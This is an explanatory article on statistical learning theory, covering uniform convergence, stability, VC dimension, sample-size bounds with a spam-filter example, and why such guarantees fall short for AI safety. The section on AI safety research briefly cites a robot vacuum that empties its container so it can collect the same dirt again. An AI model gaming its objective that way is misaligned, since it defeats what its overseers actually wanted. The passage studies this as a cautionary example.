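# Learnability, stability and uniform convergence, and what they guarantee about learned behaviour

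## What a learning guarantee promises

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies when a rule learned from a finite sample of data will do well on new data. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid much of its foundation around 1970. A typical theorem is that, given enough examples, a learning procedure will return a rule whose average error on new cases is close to the best available.

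The theory has two main explanations of why this happens. One is uniform convergence, which means that averages over the sample are accurate for every candidate rule at once, so it is safe to pick the candidate with the best average. The other is stability, which means that the result of learning hardly depends on any single example, so it cannot depend much on which examples happened to be drawn. In the standard problems of classification and regression, a problem is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds, so for a long time uniform convergence seemed to be a complete explanation. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) showed that in a more general setting some problems are learnable without uniform convergence, and that stability explains why.

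### The terms, applied to a spam filter

Take a program that sorts e-mail into spam and everything else. An *example*, z, is one message together with its correct label. The messages come from an unknown *distribution*, D, which determines how probable each one is. A *hypothesis*, h, is one candidate filter. The *hypothesis class*, H, is the set of all filters the program could end up with, such as every way of giving points to 5,000 words and choosing a score above which a message goes to the spam folder. The *loss*, f(h; z), measures how badly h does on z. Here it is 1 if the filter misfiles the message and 0 otherwise.

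The quantity everyone cares about is the *population risk*, the expected loss on a fresh message:

F(h) = E[ f(h; z) ], where z comes from D.

For the spam filter this is the error rate on future mail. Nobody can compute it, since nobody knows D. What the program can compute is the *empirical risk*, the average loss on a training sample S of m messages:

Fₛ(h) = (1/m) · [ f(h; z₁) + … + f(h; zₘ) ].

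The *generalization gap* is the population risk minus the empirical risk of the hypothesis the program returned. A filter that misfiles 1 per cent of the training mail and 4 per cent of new mail has a gap of 3 percentage points.

A *learner*, A, is a procedure that takes a sample S and returns a hypothesis A(S). The obvious one is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which returns a hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk. Several hypotheses may tie for the lowest, so ERM describes a family of learners. An *asymptotic ERM* may miss the lowest empirical risk on a small sample, but its empirical risk approaches the minimum as the sample grows.

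A problem is *learnable* if some learner's population risk approaches the lowest in the class, F*, at one rate that holds for every distribution:

E[ F(A(S)) − F* ] ≤ ε(m) for all D, with ε(m) shrinking to zero as m grows.

The guarantee compares the learned filter with the best filter in the class, which may not be a good one. If the best way of scoring those 5,000 words still misfiles 10 per cent of the mail, a successful learner's error rate gets close to 10 per cent and stays there. The definition is useful in practice because it requires a single rate that holds for any mail, so a user can work out how much data is enough without knowing what her mail looks like.

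*Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, calls this the distribution-free setting, in which the learner assumes as little as possible about D. But the theory does assume that the examples are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that each message comes from the same D and that no message affects the chance of another. Real mail violates both conditions. One spam campaign sends thousands of near-copies, so its messages are not independent. Spammers also change their wording once a filter starts to catch them, so D changes, which is why the textbook gives spam as a case where the source of the data may be an adversary. This change is an instance of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a system trained on and the data it meets in use, and even a theorem that holds for every D may not apply after it.

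Many results take a slightly different form, called *probably approximately correct* (PAC): with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned hypothesis has a risk within ε of the best. This probability is the chance of drawing a training sample that leads to such a hypothesis, not the chance that the next message lands in the right folder. *Outcome Logic* (2023), a paper on proving programs correct, similarly defines a learning program as correct if its hypothesis has small error with high probability, so a "correct" program can still return a filter that makes mistakes every day.

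### Testing a finished model

The simplest guarantee in the field needs no theory of learning at all. Suppose the filter is finished and somebody collects 10,000 fresh labelled messages from the same source, none of which played any part in building it. The filter's losses on them are 10,000 independent numbers between 0 and 1 with mean F(h). *Hoeffding's inequality* says that the average of n such numbers lies further than ε from the true mean with probability at most

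2 · exp(−2nε²).

Setting this bound equal to 0.05 and solving for ε with n = 10,000 gives √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. So, with 95 per cent confidence, the true error rate lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured one. If the filter misfiled 3 per cent of the test messages, that range is roughly 1.6 to 4.4 per cent.

This calculation is the same whether the filter is a list of forbidden words or a neural network with a trillion parameters. Halving the margin takes four times as many messages, which is inconvenient but rarely prohibitive. The held-out test is very hard to beat for estimating the average error of one model on one distribution, so any more elaborate theorem needs to offer something the test does not.

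The guarantee fails, however, if the test messages were used to choose the filter. Suppose 1,000 worthless filters label mail by tossing a fair coin for each message, so that each has a true error rate of 50 per cent, and all are tested on the same 100 messages. The luckiest will typically get about 66 right. That is 16 percentage points above its true accuracy, while Hoeffding's inequality allows a single fixed filter a margin of about 14 points on 100 messages. The inequality still holds for each filter named in advance, but not for "whichever filter scored best", because that choice depends on the messages, and the chosen filter's losses on them are no longer a fair sample of its losses in general. Training scores always have this problem, because training searches for a hypothesis that scores well on the training examples. Test scores gradually develop it if developers keep trying new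 versions on the same test set and keeping the best one.

### Two ways to repair the argument

One fix is to require accuracy for all the candidates at once. The lecture notes *Introduction to Learning Theory* do this by combining Hoeffding's inequality with the *union bound*, which limits the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong to the sum of their separate chances. With k candidates, the bound on the failure probability rises to 2k · exp(−2nε²). For the 1,000 coin-tossers and 100 messages, the margin becomes 23 percentage points, which covers the lucky winner's 16.

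Covering many candidates at once widens the margin less than one might expect. With 10,000 messages, the margin is about 3 percentage points for a million candidates, against 1.4 for a single one. But the margin grows with the logarithm of k, and modern classes are enormous. A filter described by 30,000 bits, less than four kilobytes, is one of 2 to the power of 30,000 candidates, and for that many the same formula gives a margin above 100 percentage points. Such a bound is *vacuous*, meaning that it is true but excludes nothing. Counting candidates doesn't work for infinite classes, so the theory instead uses measures of richness such as the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a class of yes-or-no rules can label in every possible way.

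*Uniform convergence* is the general name for what this repair achieves. As the sample grows, the largest difference between empirical and population risk over the whole class goes to zero:

sup over D of E[ sup over h in H of | F(h) − Fₛ(h) | ] → 0 as m → ∞.

("Sup" means the largest value, or the limit the values approach if there is no largest.) Once this holds, ERM works. Suppose every candidate's empirical risk is within ε of its population risk. Then the filter that ERM returns has a population risk at most ε above its empirical risk. Its empirical risk is no higher than that of the best filter in the class, and the best filter's empirical risk is at most ε above F*. So the returned filter's population risk is at most 2ε above F*.

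The other repair leaves the class alone and looks at the learner. Write S⁽ⁱ⁾ for the sample S with its i-th example replaced by a different one. In the version of *stability* that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call uniform-RO (for "replace one"), a learner is stable if, for every sample, every set of replacements and every example z′,

(1/m) · Σᵢ | f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′) − f(A(S); z′) | ≤ ε(m), with ε(m) → 0.

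In words: replace one training example, train again, and on average over which example was replaced, the loss of the result barely moves.

To see how stability relates to performance on new data, suppose one filter is trained on S and a second on S with one message replaced by a fresh one. Only the second filter has trained on the fresh message. On average, therefore, the first filter's loss on that message equals its population risk, while the second filter's loss on it equals the empirical risk. If replacing a single message hardly changes the loss, those two risks must be close, so the expected generalization gap is small. This argument does not depend on how many filters the class contains.

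Uniform convergence is a property of a class together with a loss, and does not depend on which learner is used. Two learners can search the same class and differ in stability, because stability is a property of the learner. The distinction matters for the nearest-neighbour method, which labels a new message by a vote among the most similar training messages. The set of rules it can produce is so rich that uniform convergence cannot explain its success, but in 1978 Rogers and Wagner proved bounds for it by analysing how sensitive it is to small changes in the sample.

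But stability alone does not make a learner useful. A learner that ignores its data and always returns the filter "nothing is spam" is perfectly stable and has a negligible generalization gap, but its filter catches no spam. A useful learner also needs low empirical risk. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues combine the two requirements in their central theorem, which states that a problem is learnable exactly when it has an asymptotic ERM that is stable in a suitable sense.

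### What a person might want proved

"The filter has a guarantee" can mean at least three things, and much confusion about learning theory comes from sliding between them.

The weakest guarantee is a low average loss, meaning that the filter rarely errs across all the mail that D produces. The standard theorems address only this, through either uniform convergence or stability.

Correct behaviour on every input is a stronger requirement than a low error rate. A filter with an error rate of 1 per cent can still lose every message from one particular hospital, if the hospital writes seldom enough. More test data reduces this problem but does not remove it. Even a filter that makes no mistakes on 10,000 test messages may, at 95 per cent confidence, have an error rate of up to 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a mail service that handles a million messages a day would misfile about 300 of them daily.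 *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, notes that probabilistic guarantees can miss rare events and rest on assumptions about the inputs that may not hold. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the user's side. If a language model that scores 90 per cent on algebra benchmarks answers "42" to a question, its score does not guarantee that this answer is right.

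Proofs that cover every input come from methods other than learning guarantees. For example, Amit and colleagues train a model to convince a separate checking program, the verifier, that each answer is correct. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, for any question and any model, however powerful. The model itself still has only an average-case guarantee. If it convinces the verifier on a share β of questions, it is correct on at least a share β − s of all questions. But the verifier very probably catches each wrong answer. This requires someone to write a verifier for the task and prove it sound, which is feasible for arithmetic but much less so for spam, where the right answer has no formal definition.

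Sometimes it is possible to prove directly that a trained object behaves correctly. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports on small trained blocks that answer yes-or-no questions by following chains of statements about people. Across three language models, all 23 successful training runs produced blocks that were proved to answer correctly at every input size, under stated conditions such as the absence of circular chains. The same checks rejected a block that had answered all 3,000 random test cases correctly. The test had let the block run until it settled, but at the number of steps it runs for in use, it gave wrong answers on chains of four statements. Such proofs are narrow because they take the block's input as given, so how well the surrounding language model reads the text still has to be tested.

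The third wish is to know which hypothesis training will return. *Output stability* would help, because it means that a fresh sample from the same distribution leads, with high probability, to the same hypothesis. Low risk is not enough, since two filters that each misfile 1 per cent of the mail can disagree on up to 2 per cent of it, and on all mail that D never produces. Ordinary stability is not enough either, because it limits changes in the loss rather than changes in the filter. Output stability is a far stronger condition, and most learners in common use come with no proof that they meet it. Even where it holds, it guarantees only that the result is repeatable, so somebody still has to check whether the hypothesis is a good one.

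### Why AI safety researchers ask for such proofs

People concerned with the safety of AI have wanted guarantees of all these kinds for more than a decade. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, in which it hoped for AI systems with mathematical proofs of good behaviour, as some operating-system software already has. The survey found that the bounds from learning theory mostly concerned i.i.d. data or simple agents that observe everything, and even there needed "prohibitively large sample sizes", so much remained to be done before anyone could be confident of what a learning agent would learn. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that control theory lets engineers guarantee an extremely low chance of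 failure for aircraft, but that modern machine learning has no equivalent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) now has a research area on the subject. Its *Learning Theory* points out that infinitely many functions can match the same training data and differ elsewhere, and that training runs with identical architectures can end in qualitatively different solutions, which is the problem of the unknown hypothesis again. It also notes that average-case bounds allow individual errors, and AISI asks for guarantees about agents that can run on the largest present-day hardware instead of idealized stand-ins. Both the 2015 survey and *Learning Theory* present the guarantees they seek as open problems.

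The 2015 survey also describes verification theorems as having the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, then the behaviour satisfies these requirements". The behaviour can still be bad if the assumptions are false or the requirements are the wrong ones. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to collect as much dirt as possible empties its container on the floor so that it can collect the same dirt again. In a learning theorem, the main assumption is usually i.i.d. data and the requirement is a low value of the loss, so if the loss measures the wrong thing, more training data will not correct the problem.

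### Four questions for any learning problem

It pays to keep the following apart when somebody claims a guarantee for a learned system:

1. Is the problem learnable?
2. Does uniform convergence hold for its hypothesis class?
3. Does a stable learner exist for it?
4. What can anyone prove about what the learner will output or do?

A yes to one of the first three questions does not imply a yes to the fourth, and the answer to the first can be yes when the answer to the second is no. The answers vary widely across the eight cases ahead. The first case is a single cut-off on a line, where nearly everything is provable. Later cases cover neural networks, language models, robots and tests of whether a model behaves as its makers intended.

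## Cut-offs on a line, where learnability and uniform convergence coincide

Suppose the spam filter's points for every word are already set, so each message gets a single score and the program only has to learn the cut-off. The filter delivers any message that scores at or below the cut-off and blocks the rest. Each cut-off is one hypothesis (textbooks call such a rule a *threshold function* or a *decision stump*). Since a cut-off can be any number, the class is infinite.

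But the class is not flexible. It can label one message in both possible ways, since a message with a score of 7 gets through if the cut-off is 8 and is blocked if it is 6. It cannot label two messages in every possible way. If they score 3 and 7, for example, no cut-off blocks the 3 and delivers the 7. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that a class can label in every possible way, so here it is 1. Any m messages with different scores divide the line into m + 1 stretches, and moving the cut-off within a stretch does not change how these messages are labelled. The infinitely many filters therefore label them in only m + 1 ways. For 20 messages, that is 21 of the 1,048,576 possible labellings.

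### Labels without noise

The easiest version of the problem assumes that a perfect cut-off t exists, with all wanted mail at or below it and all spam above. *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (2020) describes a learner for this case that returns the highest score among the wanted messages in the training sample. That score cannot exceed t, so the filter never delivers spam. Its only mistake is to block wanted messages that score between the learned cut-off and t.

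If a strip just below t contains 5 per cent of all mail and at least one training message falls in it, the learned cut-off is in the strip too, and the error rate is at most 5 per cent. The chance that m independent messages all fall outside the strip is 0.95 to the power of m, which drops below 5 per cent at m = 59.

An arbitrary ERM needs slightly more data. It may choose any cut-off between the highest wanted message and the lowest spam message, so it can err on either side of t, and the argument needs another strip above t. The chance that the sample misses at least one of the two strips is at most 2 · exp(−εm), where ε is the share of mail in each. Requiring this to be at most δ gives

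m ≥ ln(2/δ) / ε,

which is 74 messages when ε and δ are both 0.05.

Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps*, proved a guarantee of this kind in Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The usual proof on paper turned out to have gaps. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) reports that textbooks often assume without proof that the learner is *measurable*, roughly that the events in the proof have well-defined probabilities, and that the formal version had to prove this. Also, if a tenth of all mail has exactly the same score, there may be no strip that contains exactly 5 per cent, so the proof has to define the strip's edge differently. None of this changes the result, but it gives an idea of how much work it takes to fully check a guarantee, even for a learner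 that only has to find a maximum.

### The argument of Vapnik and Chervonenkis

Real mail is noisy. One wanted message with an unusually high score would make the learner that returns the maximum set its cut-off far up the line, and nearly all spam would get through. ERM does better because it counts errors, but the strip argument no longer applies to it. No cut-off is perfect, so the learner has to compare error rates that it can only estimate. For this it needs uniform convergence, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis found a way to prove for infinite classes.

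Their proof first replaces the population risk with the empirical risk on a second sample, S′, of m fresh messages. Suppose some cut-off's empirical risk on S is more than ε away from its population risk. If mε² is at least 2, then with probability at least one half, its empirical risk on S′ is within ε/2 of its population risk, and so its empirical risks on S and S′ differ by more than ε/2. The probability that some cut-off's empirical risk on S is more than ε away from its population risk is therefore at most twice the probability that some cut-off's empirical risks on S and S′ differ by more than ε/2.

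Next, pair each message in S with one in S′, and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether the two change places. All 2m messages come independently from the same distribution, so the swaps do not alter any probability. But the coins now decide the sign of each term in the difference between the two averages. If the difference exceeds ε/2, one of the samples must contribute more than ε/4. At the cost of another factor of 2, it is therefore enough to study a sum over S alone:

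(1/m) · [ σ₁ f(h; z₁) + … + σₘ f(h; zₘ) ],

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

With the messages fixed, only the coins are random. Two cut-offs that agree on all m messages have the same losses on them, and so the same sum. The infinitely many cut-offs therefore produce at most m + 1 different sums, and the union bound applies again.

For any one of these sums, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large value. The terms lie between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide as that of a loss between 0 and 1, which divides the exponent by 4. The margin is ε/4 instead of ε, which divides it by another 16. A given sum therefore exceeds ε/4 in size with probability at most 2 · exp(−mε²/32). Multiplying by m + 1 for the union bound, and by the two factors of 2 from before, gives the final result:

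P( some cut-off's empirical risk is more than ε from its population risk ) ≤ 8(m + 1) · exp(−mε²/32).

As m grows, the exponential shrinks faster than m + 1 rises, so the bound goes to zero. It does not depend on D, so this is uniform convergence.

### Seventy-four messages or 222,600

With ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula requires about 222,600 messages. This is a fair comparison with the 74 above, because on noiseless data ERM has an empirical risk of zero, and uniform convergence to within 5 percentage points then guarantees an error rate of at most 5 per cent. Here are the sample sizes that various arguments give for the same two numbers:

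| What the argument guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence | Messages needed |
|---|---|
| Error of at most 5 per cent without noise, for the learner that returns the highest wanted score | 59 |
| Error of at most 5 per cent without noise, for any ERM | 74 |
| The measured error of one filter fixed in advance is within 5 points of the truth (Hoeffding) | 738 |
| The same for every cut-off at once | about 222,600 |
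| With noise, ERM is within 5 points of the best cut-off | about 965,000 |

The last figure is larger because ERM's error can exceed the best in the class by up to 2ε, as the previous section showed, so ε in the formula must be 2.5 points.

The ratio between 222,600 and 74 is about 3,000, which is the product of 20, 32 and 4.7. Only the factor of 20 reflects a real difference in difficulty. Without noise, the learner needs just one message to land in a strip that holds 5 per cent of the mail, and on average one in 20 does. With noise, the learner may have to distinguish a cut-off that misfiles 10 per cent of mail from one that misfiles 15 per cent, and the margin of error of an average shrinks only as one over the square root of the sample size. The required sample therefore scales as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, which at ε = 0.05 means 400 instead of 20. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives lower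 bounds with the same two rates, so no learner can avoid this difference.

The 32 comes from repeatedly halving the margin in the proof, and the 4.7 from the logarithm of the number of labellings. Both are largely artefacts of the proof. A sharper analysis shows that a sample proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² is enough for a class of VC dimension d, with no term that grows with m, although the theorem does not specify the constant. The simplest proof in the textbook gives a looser bound. It bounds the average of the largest error and then converts it into a probability, which for cut-offs requires more than 5 million messages. The size of such a bound can therefore depend more on the proof than on the problem. The bounds also cover the worst possible distribution, which real data seldom resemble, and experiments by Cohn and Tesauro in 1992 showed that much smaller samples can be enough in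 practice.

### From cut-offs to any class with a finite VC dimension

Only one step of the proof used any fact about cut-offs, namely the count of m + 1 labellings. For other classes, the *Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma* provides the count. A class of VC dimension d can label m points in at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

ways, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m points. For d = 1 this is exactly m + 1. Once m exceeds d + 1, the sum is at most (em/d) to the power of d, with e ≈ 2.718. For d = 10 and 1,000 points, that limit has 25 digits, while the number of conceivable labellings has 302.

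The proof shows something slightly stronger, that a class can label a set of points in at most as many ways as the set has *shattered* subsets, which are those the class can label in every possible way. The empty set counts as shattered. If we remove one point, then by induction the remaining points have at most as many labellings as there are shattered subsets without the removed point. Some of these labellings extend to the removed point with either label, and each of those adds one labelling of the full set. There are at most as many of these extra labellings as there are shattered subsets containing the removed point. Adding the two bounds proves the claim. For cut-offs, the shattered subsets are the empty set and the m single points, which gives m + 1 again.

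Several people found the lemma independently. Norbert Sauer proved it in answer to a question from Paul Erdős. Saharon Shelah and Micha Perles needed it for mathematical logic, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis needed it for learning. *Understanding Machine Learning* repeats a story that Perles later proved it again, having forgotten his first proof.

With this count in place of m + 1, the bound still goes to zero, because the exponential factor shrinks faster than any fixed power of m grows. Every class of yes-or-no rules with a finite VC dimension therefore has uniform convergence. The number of adjustable parameters is a poor guide to whether a class has finite VC dimension. A cut-off has one parameter, and so does the rule that blocks a message with score x whenever sin(θx) is positive, but the class of sine rules has infinite VC dimension. There are sets of scores of every finite size that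 the sine rules can label in every possible way, because a large θ makes the wave oscillate very fast.

### Infinite VC dimension defeats every learner

For the converse, suppose a class has infinite VC dimension, and fix any learner and any sample size m. The class can label some set of 2m points in every possible way. Let D pick each of these points with equal probability, and set each point's correct label with a single coin toss. However the tosses come out, some rule in the class matches all the labels, so the lowest risk in the class is zero.

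The learner sees at most m of the 2m points. On the others it can only guess, so it is wrong half the time. At least half of the probability lies on these unseen points, so its expected error is at least one quarter. This is an average over all outcomes of the coin flips, so for at least one fixed labelling the learner's expected error is also at least one quarter. With k points in place of 2m, the same reasoning gives an expected error of at least (k − m)/(2k), which approaches one half, the error of random guessing, as k grows. Results of this type are called *no-free-lunch theorems*.

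The bad distribution can differ with the sample size, so a learner may still succeed eventually on each distribution, at a speed that depends on the distribution. But learnability requires one rate that holds for all distributions, and the learner cannot have one.

### The equivalence

Together, the two halves give what textbooks call the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. *Learnability Beyond Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2012) presents it as a loop of implications. A finite VC dimension implies uniform convergence, by Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1971 theorem. Uniform convergence implies that ERM learns the class, and therefore that the class is learnable. Learnability implies a finite VC dimension, by the no-free-lunch argument, so the four properties are equivalent.

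It took almost two decades to establish the full loop of implications. Leslie Valiant introduced PAC learning to computer science in 1984, and he also required the learner to run efficiently. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth connected his definition with the VC dimension in 1989.

One practical consequence is that nobody has to search for an ingenious learner. In yes-or-no classification, if ERM cannot learn a class at a uniform rate, nothing else can. (The theorem ignores computing time, and finding the rule with the lowest empirical risk can be very slow for classes more complicated than cut-offs.)

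A similar result holds for regression, where a hypothesis predicts a number, such as how many minutes a user will spend on a message. The VC dimension does not apply to such predictions, so the theory uses the *fat-shattering dimension*. For a chosen gap γ, this is the size of the largest set of points that can be given reference levels so that, for every choice of "above" or "below" at each point, some hypothesis in the class is on the chosen side of every level by at least γ. Alon, Ben-David and colleagues proved in 1997 that having a finite dimension for every γ is sufficient for uniform convergence and necessary for learnability. Villa, Rosasco and Poggio (2013), in *On Learnability, Complexity and Stability*, state the equivalence for bounded outcomes with squared or absolute error, and call its extension to other losses an open question. The equivalence fails for some problems outside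 classification and regression, including the next case, averaging with missing coordinates.

### Stability gives the same answer here

In 2006 Mukherjee and colleagues added stability to the list of equivalent properties. Their version removes a training example, whereas the version in the previous section replaces one. It compares the predictor ERM learns from the full sample with the one it learns without the i-th example, using their losses on that example. ERM is stable in this sense if the two losses differ by at most β with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution, with both β and δ shrinking to zero as the sample grows. For yes-or-no classification, a class is learnable exactly when ERM on it is stable.

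This is easy to verify for the noiseless learner that returns the highest wanted score as its cut-off. Removing a message changes the cut-off only if that message was the highest wanted one, and then the new filter misfiles it. By symmetry, the chance that the i-th message is the highest wanted one is at most 1 in m, so β is zero and δ is 1/m. The learner still lacks output stability, because the exact cut-off differs from one sample to the next when scores vary continuously.

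Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out a weakness in using this result to argue that stability explains learning as well as uniform convergence does. Mukherjee and colleagues' proof that learnable classes have a stable ERM relies on those classes having uniform convergence, so it covers only problems where uniform convergence already explains learning.

Nearest-neighbour rules are a better example of why stability is useful. On the line, the k training messages with the closest scores vote on each new message. With k = 1, the rule can produce any labelling of any finite set of points if the training sample contains those points with the desired labels, so its VC dimension is infinite. Its empirical risk is also useless, because each training message is its own nearest neighbour and the risk is therefore zero as long as no two messages share a score.

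Rogers and Wagner's bounds are based on the *leave-one-out estimate* instead. To compute it, we remove each message in turn, classify it by a vote of its k nearest neighbours among the rest, and record whether the result is right. The fraction of wrong results is a reasonable estimate of the error rate if no single message can affect it much. On a line, a message can be among the k nearest neighbours of at most k messages on each side. With k = 5 and a sample of 10,000, each message therefore votes on at most 10 of the other 9,999. Limiting each message's influence in this way keeps the variance of the estimate small.

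Rogers and Wagner's bounds show that the estimated error rate of a nearest-neighbour rule is close to its true error rate. They do not establish learnability, because they do not show that the true error rate will be low after a known number of examples, and the no-free-lunch argument rules out any such guarantee. These rules also do not contradict the result of Mukherjee and colleagues. With k = 1, the rule is an ERM but is unstable, since removing a message can turn its loss on that message from 0 to 1. With a large k, the rule is stable because one vote rarely decides the outcome, but it no longer fits the training labels perfectly, so it is not an ERM for so rich a class.

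### What the theorem justifies

Learnability guarantees only a result close to that of the best cut-off, and for some mail even the best cut-off is bad. Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 90, that all spam scores between 30 and 60, and that the mail above 60 consists of newsletters the user subscribes to, which score high because of their breathless style. A cut-off at 30 blocks every newsletter and a cut-off at 90 delivers all the spam, so each misfiles a third of the mail, and no other cut-off does better.

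Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, calls this kind of guarantee *model-relative*. The risk of the best rule in the class is the *approximation error*, and the learned rule's additional risk is the *estimation error*. The theorem bounds only the estimation error. By the no-free-lunch argument, no class is a good choice for all distributions, so confidence that a class contains a decent rule has to come from knowledge of the subject. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected in 1999 that the results cover only the lucky case in which a small class, chosen before seeing the data, includes a rule that fits, and that they don't help in choosing the class. Sterkenburg accepts this but thinks the theorem still supports a useful argument, because people always start from some beliefs about a problem. If they want a guarantee, they must express those beliefs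 as a class with a finite VC dimension, and a smaller dimension gives a stronger guarantee.

This is a limited defence of *Occam's razor*, the principle of preferring simplicity. It concerns the simplicity of a class, not of a single rule, so a list of ten bizarre filters has the same guarantee as a list of ten plain ones. Preferring simplicity also stops being useful at the extreme, since the simplest class contains only one rule and leaves nothing to learn.

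In a sequel also titled *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) emphasizes that uniform convergence does provide some protection against a badly chosen class. It makes the empirical risk informative for every rule, including bad ones. In the newsletter example, with 222,600 messages, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that every cut-off has a training error above 28 per cent, so the developer would very probably notice that something was wrong. The developer would get no such warning from the nearest-neighbour rule with k = 1, because its training error is zero on any data without ties.

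Sterkenburg cautions that the 95 per cent is a probability over samples. Once a particular sample has produced a filter with a training error of 3 per cent, the theorem does not strictly imply that this filter's error rate is probably close to 3 per cent. That conclusion needs a further step. One can reason that either the two numbers are close or something very unusual has happened, and dismiss the second possibility. Or one can always act as if they were close, and accept being wrong in a small share of cases over the long run. Both steps are respectable in statistics, but neither is part of the theorem, and a held-out test needs one of them too.

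A developer who sees a training error of 33 per cent will want a richer class, and the theory can automate part of that choice. *Structural risk minimization*, also due to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, starts from a whole sequence of classes: filters with one cut-off, filters with up to two (deliver, block, deliver again), and so on. The class with up to n cut-offs has VC dimension n. Each class gets a weight w, and the weights sum to at most 1. The learner then minimizes the empirical risk plus a penalty proportional to

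√( (VC dimension − ln w − ln δ) / m ).

With 10,000 messages, δ = 0.05 and weights that halve with each additional cut-off, moving from one cut-off to two raises the square root by about 0.4 percentage points. In the newsletter example, the second cut-off lowers the training error by about 33 points, so the learner chooses two cut-offs and finds the good filter unless the constant multiplying the square root is enormous. But the union of all these classes has infinite VC dimension, so no single sample size is enough for every distribution. The amount of mail the learner needs depends on how many cut-offs a good filter requires, which the developer does not know in advance.

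## Averaging with missing coordinates, learnable without uniform convergence

Suppose a researcher has a questionnaire with 1,024 questions, and each respondent leaves about half of them blank. The researcher wants to find the most typical set of answers. One example consists of a list of answers, x, and a list of zeros and ones, α, in which α[i] is 1 if the respondent answered question i. A hypothesis h is also a list of 1,024 numbers. Its loss is its distance from the respondent's answers, counting only the questions that person answered:

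f(h; (x, α)) = √( Σᵢ α[i] · (h[i] − x[i])² ).

The points x and h lie in a space with 1,024 dimensions, and each must have length at most 1. The length ‖h‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates of h. The task is to find the centre of a distribution when about half of each example's coordinates are missing.

The loss is *convex* in h, meaning that the loss at the midpoint between two hypotheses is at most the average of their losses, so a search for the minimum cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not global. The loss is also *Lipschitz* with constant L = 1, meaning that moving h by a distance t changes the loss by at most t. Problems with these two properties are called *stochastic convex optimization* problems. The equivalence of learnability and uniform convergence in classification and regression does not cover this case, because the researcher is not predicting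 a label or a number from an input.

### Ten respondents and 1,024 questions

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a population in which everyone's answer to every question is 0, but respondents leave each question blank with probability 1/2. The true centre is the all-zero list, and its population risk is 0.

With 10 respondents, the probability that nobody answers a given question is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1/1,024. The probability that at least one of the 1,024 questions gets no answers is therefore

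1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^1,024 ≈ 0.63.

Let j be such a question, and let eⱼ be the hypothesis that has a 1 for question j and a 0 for every other question. Its empirical risk is 0, because no respondent in the sample answered the one question it gets wrong. A new respondent answers question j with probability 1/2, so the population risk of eⱼ is 1/2. An ERM may return eⱼ, since it fits the sample as well as the correct answer does.

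Doubling the number of respondents to 20 reduces the chance that some question in this questionnaire gets no answers to about 0.1 per cent. But a questionnaire with 1,048,576 questions brings the chance back to 63 per cent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use infinitely many coordinates to make ERM fail at every sample size with a single problem. However many people respond, with probability 1 some question gets no answers. The hypotheses then belong to a *Hilbert space*, which here consists of the infinite lists of numbers whose squares have a finite sum, so that each list still has a length.

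One could object that a sensible ERM would break the tie in favour of the all-zero list. A small addition to the loss makes this impossible:

0.01 · Σᵢ 2⁻ⁱ · (h[i] − 1)².

This term pulls every coordinate slightly towards 1, and it makes the empirical risk strictly convex, so there is only one minimizer, ĥ. On a question that nobody answered, nothing opposes the pull. Without the limit on length, the minimizer would therefore have a 1 there and a length of at least 1. It follows that with the limit, ĥ has a length of exactly 1. Its population risk is then at least

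E[ √( Σᵢ α[i] · ĥ[i]² ) ] ≥ E[ Σᵢ α[i] · ĥ[i]² ] = ½ · ‖ĥ‖² = ½,

where the first step holds because a number between 0 and 1 is never larger than its square root. The all-zero list has a population risk of 0.01. So the only hypothesis that ERM can return is worse than the best by at least 0.49, and more data never improve it.

### A penalty on length makes the learner stable

The problem is learnable all the same. Instead of the empirical risk alone, the learner can minimize

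Fₛ(h) + (λ/2) · ‖h‖²,

where λ is a positive number that the researcher chooses. Adding a penalty like this is an old technique called *regularization*. It works here because it makes the learner stable, and the proof covers every convex Lipschitz problem.

The penalty makes the function *λ-strongly convex*, so it rises away from its minimum at least as fast as a parabola. If ĥ minimizes such a function g, then g(h) − g(ĥ) ≥ (λ/2) · ‖h − ĥ‖² for every h. Let f now include the penalty, with Lipschitz constant L. Let ĥ be the minimizer for the sample S, and h′ the minimizer for the same sample with the i-th example replaced.

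On the new sample, h′ is at least as good as ĥ. If it is worse on S, the whole difference must come from the old and the new i-th example, each of which has a weight of 1/m in its average. On each of them the losses of ĥ and h′ differ by at most L · ‖h′ − ĥ‖, so

Fₛ(h′) − Fₛ(ĥ) ≤ (2L/m) · ‖h′ − ĥ‖.

By strong convexity, the left-hand side is at least (λ/2) · ‖h′ − ĥ‖². Combining the two gives ‖h′ − ĥ‖ ≤ 4L/(λm), and using the Lipschitz property once more gives, for every example z′,

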